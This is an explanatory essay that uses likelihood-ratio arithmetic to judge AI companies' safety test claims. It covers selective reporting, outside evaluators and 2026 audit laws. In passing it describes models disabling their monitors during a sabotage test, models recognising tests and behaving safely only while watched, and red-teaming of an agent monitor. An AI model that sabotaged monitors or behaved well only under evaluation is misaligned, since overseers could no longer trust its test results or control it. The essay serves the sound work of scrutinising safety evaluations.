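Suppose a company announces that its new model passed a sabotage test, in which the model does ordinary programming work and occasionally gets a chance to disable the software that monitors it. "The model is safe" is too vague to evaluate. A better claim specifies a version, a behaviour and a threshold: "The version we released tries to disable its monitor in fewer than one task in 1,000." Below, "safe" means only that the model meets this threshold.

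The reader could also check which settings and model versions the tests left out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), thinks it is "very difficult" to make sure that results apply outside the settings tested. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

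The second step is easy here because passing a safety test lets the company release the model, and AI companies have been slow to publicise their own products' failures.

The third step takes more imagination, because the reader has to think of ways the company could have given an unsafe model another chance to pass. It could have changed the model's instructions or tools, discarded some runs as broken, counted an ambiguous attempt as harmless, or moved the threshold.

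For the fourth step, the reader can start with how much work it takes to repeat the test. A company can repeat an automated test many times in a day, but not one that needs weeks of expert work. Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which shows how high the number can go when testing is easy. Lawsuits sometimes provide other clues. OpenAI described six cases of misbehaviour in September 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation comes from an opponent and counts incidents instead of tests, but it suggests that the six were a small selection.

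### Working out the ratio

Suppose a safety test passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. If the company chose the test in advance, ran it once and would have published either result, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. A reader should then raise her probability that the model is safe from, say, 0.5 to 0.75.

If the company instead tries three independent settings and reports the best result, the model passes unless it fails all three. A safe model then passes with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The ratio falls to 1.5, and her belief rises only to 0.60.

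She doesn't know which rule the company followed. If she thinks the two rules are equally likely, averaging over them as in the filter example gives 0.95 / 0.48, or about 2.0.

| What the company did | Pass if safe | Pass if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Best of three settings | 0.999 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
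| Either of these, with even odds | 0.95 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| One test if safe, best of three if unsafe | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Best of ten settings | almost 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

In the third row, the announcement raises her belief by about 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the discount is about a third. The even odds are a guess, but her final belief isn't very sensitive to them. If she put the chance of a single fixed test anywhere between 10% and 90%, her belief would be between 0.61 and 0.73.

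The fourth row covers a more serious problem, which is that a company with a worrying model may run more tests than one with a good model, as with the filters. The reader's belief is then lower than under either of the first two rules. If she takes this possibility seriously but thinks more than three settings unlikely, she could report a best guess of 0.66 and a range of 0.58 to 0.75. If she can't rule out ten settings, the bottom of the range is about 0.51, and the announcement may be nearly worthless as evidence.

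These figures assume that the settings are independent. Three versions of one test on one model will often agree, and if they always agreed, the ratio would return to 3. If a company made small changes to its test, a reader should therefore discount its result less than the second row implies.

The reader also needs some basis for the 0.9 and the 0.3. Testers could estimate the 0.3 by running the test on models they have trained to misbehave. People can also try to defeat a safeguard directly. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found a number of new weaknesses. This is a reason not to assume a low miss rate, though it doesn't tell the reader what the rate is. If the sabotage test passes 60% of unsafe models rather than 30%, even a single fixed test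 has a ratio of only 1.5. That weakens the evidence as much as letting the company choose among three settings.

### What an outside pass adds

Suppose an outside laboratory now runs the fixed test and would publish either result. If its errors are independent of the company's, a pass multiplies the odds by a further factor of 3. The combined ratio is about 6, which raises the reader's belief from 0.66 to 0.86. Her range moves from 0.58–0.75 to 0.80–0.90. If the laboratory reports a failure, her belief falls to 0.22.

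This helps the reader more than investigating the company would, because even proof that the company ran a single fixed test would raise her belief only from 0.66 to 0.75.

The calculation assumes that an unsafe model that passed the company's test still has only a 0.3 chance of passing the laboratory's test. But a model that passed the company's test by recognising it and behaving well may pass the laboratory's test in the same way.

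| Chance that an unsafe model which passed the company's test also passes the laboratory's | Ratio of the laboratory's pass | Belief after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 |

In the last row the outside pass adds nothing, although the laboratory is honest and has no stake in the answer.

A flaw shared by every test also limits how confident a reader can become, however many tests the model passes. Suppose a regulator starts out 50% sure that a model is safe and wants to be 99% sure. She needs a combined likelihood ratio of 99, and five independent passes with a ratio of 3 each would give 3⁵ = 243. But if a tenth of unsafe models can detect every test of this kind and behave safely during it, the combined ratio can't exceed 10, which caps her confidence at about 91%.

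Checking a safety result with a different method helps more than repeating the company's test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists methodological independence and confirmation of the company's results as separate possible benefits of outside assessment. Rerunning the company's test can expose selective reporting. An outsider might find a flaw in the test itself by reading the model's unedited reasoning or studying its behaviour in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

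Outside investigators can have weaknesses too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators themselves said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If they also tend to miss the same things as the agents under investigation, the investigation is less independent than it looks.

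A review of the company's own evidence is weaker than a new test. METR saw some of the unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. A reviewer in that position can find errors in the argument but may not know which other results the company had.

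### When the company reports a failure

A reader can use the same test to weigh a company's admission that its model failed. A safe model fails with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.7, so a failure on a single fixed test multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.

If the company was trying to hide failures, it would report one only when the model failed in all three settings. This happens with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 for a safe model and 0.7³ = 0.343 for an unsafe one, so a reported failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 343.

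Some critics think AI companies profit from alarming people. A company with that aim would report a failure if any of the three results was a failure. The probability of a reported failure would then be 0.271 if the model is safe and 0.973 if it is unsafe, so the report would count only 3.6 to 1 against safety.

| Company's rule | Ratio for safety after a pass | Belief after a pass | Ratio against safety after a failure | Belief after a failure |
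|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Reports the best of three | 1.5 | 0.60 | 343 | 0.003 |
| Reports the worst of three | 27 | 0.96 | 3.6 | 0.22 |

An admission is therefore exceptionally strong evidence only if the reader knows which result the company wanted. If she thinks the company was equally likely to be hiding failures or seeking them, an admission favors the model being unsafe by 4.8 to 1, less than the same report from a disinterested laboratory would. Even a 10% suspicion that the company wanted to cause alarm reduces the ratio from 343 to about 14, because a company hiding its failures would almost never report one for a safe model, and so nearly all false alarms come from companies that want to cause alarm.

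A ratio of 14 is still twice the ratio for a failure reported by a disinterested laboratory. A reader who thinks OpenAI or Anthropic probably dislikes admitting failures should therefore take their admissions very seriously without treating them as proof.

The figure of 343 also assumes that the three settings are independent, and it would fall back to 7 if they always agreed. It applies only when the company was free to stay silent, not when journalists were about to publish the story anyway.

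### What should shrink the discount

The company could remove the discount in the sabotage example by publishing in advance the setting, the threshold and the rule for discarding runs, and by committing to run the test only once.

Reporting every run helps even if the company did try three settings. "The model passed" could describe any of these results:

| Results in three settings | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a prior of 0.5 |
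|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 27 | 0.96 |
| Two passes, one failure | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| One pass, two failures | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A company with three passes gains most from publishing the full record, at least if outsiders can check that it is complete.

Releasing the transcripts lets outsiders check whether the company discarded a damaging run or graded an attempt too leniently. Some transcripts contain information that would help attackers, so the company may need to show those to outsiders in confidence.

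Outsiders must also be free to publish. If there is only one reviewer, the company's right to block a report does not weaken a favourable one, for the same reason that the filter company's power to withhold a result did not weaken a favourable one when it ran a single test. But if three reviewers each run the test and the company releases only the favourable reports, it is choosing among results again. The survey respondents who sharply reduced their trust when a company could review a paper in advance were right to worry about this.

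The company can reduce the problem by naming every reviewer at the start. Suppose a reader knows there are three reviewers and sees one favourable report. If the other two reports would have appeared had they been favourable, she can treat them as unfavourable, and the combined ratio is 3 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 0.06, as in the last row of the table. She would need to allow for the possibility that a missing review is unfinished.

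Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI proposed in September 2026 include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the company adjusts its model until it passes a test it first failed, the pass may show only that the company fitted the model to that test. The reader needs the original result and a new test of the adjusted model.

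### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its cooperation. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donations don't give it access to unreleased models. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its four-company report, including how readily it objected when they asked to remove information. Some of the removed details supported the report's main claims, and METR did not always tell readers that details had been removed.

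Suppose dependence of this kind leads an outside laboratory to soften one in five of its failures so that they read like passes. It would then pass 92% of safe models and 44% of unsafe ones, which lowers the ratio for a pass from 3 to 2.1. After passes from both the company and the laboratory, the reader's belief that the model is safe would be 0.81 instead of 0.86. If the laboratory softened half its failures, that belief would be 0.74. As with the filter company, any failure the laboratory did report would keep its full weight of 7 to 1.

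Some evaluators have closer financial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. An evaluator could also have an interest in reporting alarming findings, which may bring it attention, donations and more work.

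Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who know which problems to ask about. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. That fear could keep even a fully independent evaluator from finding a failure.

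### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

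Anthropic gives some other evaluators less freedom to publish. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Because Anthropic announced the review, readers will at least notice if SecureBio's report doesn't appear.

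OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

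Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. Under the agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A reader therefore shouldn't treat a favourable report as evidence about those models, even though Transluce will have examined at least one. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is direct evidence of how OpenAI selects what outsiders see.

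| Evaluator and company | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and staff | Redactions, and confirmation of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

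Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones made similar criticisms. It is an interested source too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support its main points. Transluce, for example, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

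OpenAI's evaluators can explain how its restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This helps a reader set a discount, because a list of what OpenAI refused narrows her guesses about how the evidence was selected, even when she cannot see the evidence itself.

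### What the accord and the laws require

OpenAI has linked its evaluation programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on September 29. The accord is a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

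Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentive to please the developer, but an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year may still have a weaker one, because the developer chooses the auditor.

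The auditor must see the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Although the developer must keep the full report, DLA Piper (2026) finds nothing in the law that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy.

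Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audit as an assessment of whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which is a different question from how much to discount a safety result. A developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise the results of its risk assessments. The law firms' accounts mention no duty to fix each test in advance, report every run or release the underlying data. A developer could presumably comply in full while reporting only the best of three settings, unless its own framework ruled that out. If a company promised in its framework to log every safety test, the annual audit might be a way to hold it to that promise.

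When Illinois enacted the law in July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency. This register would help a reader find out who checked a company's work. To calculate the discount in the sabotage example, she would still need the company to disclose how many times it ran the test and in which settings.
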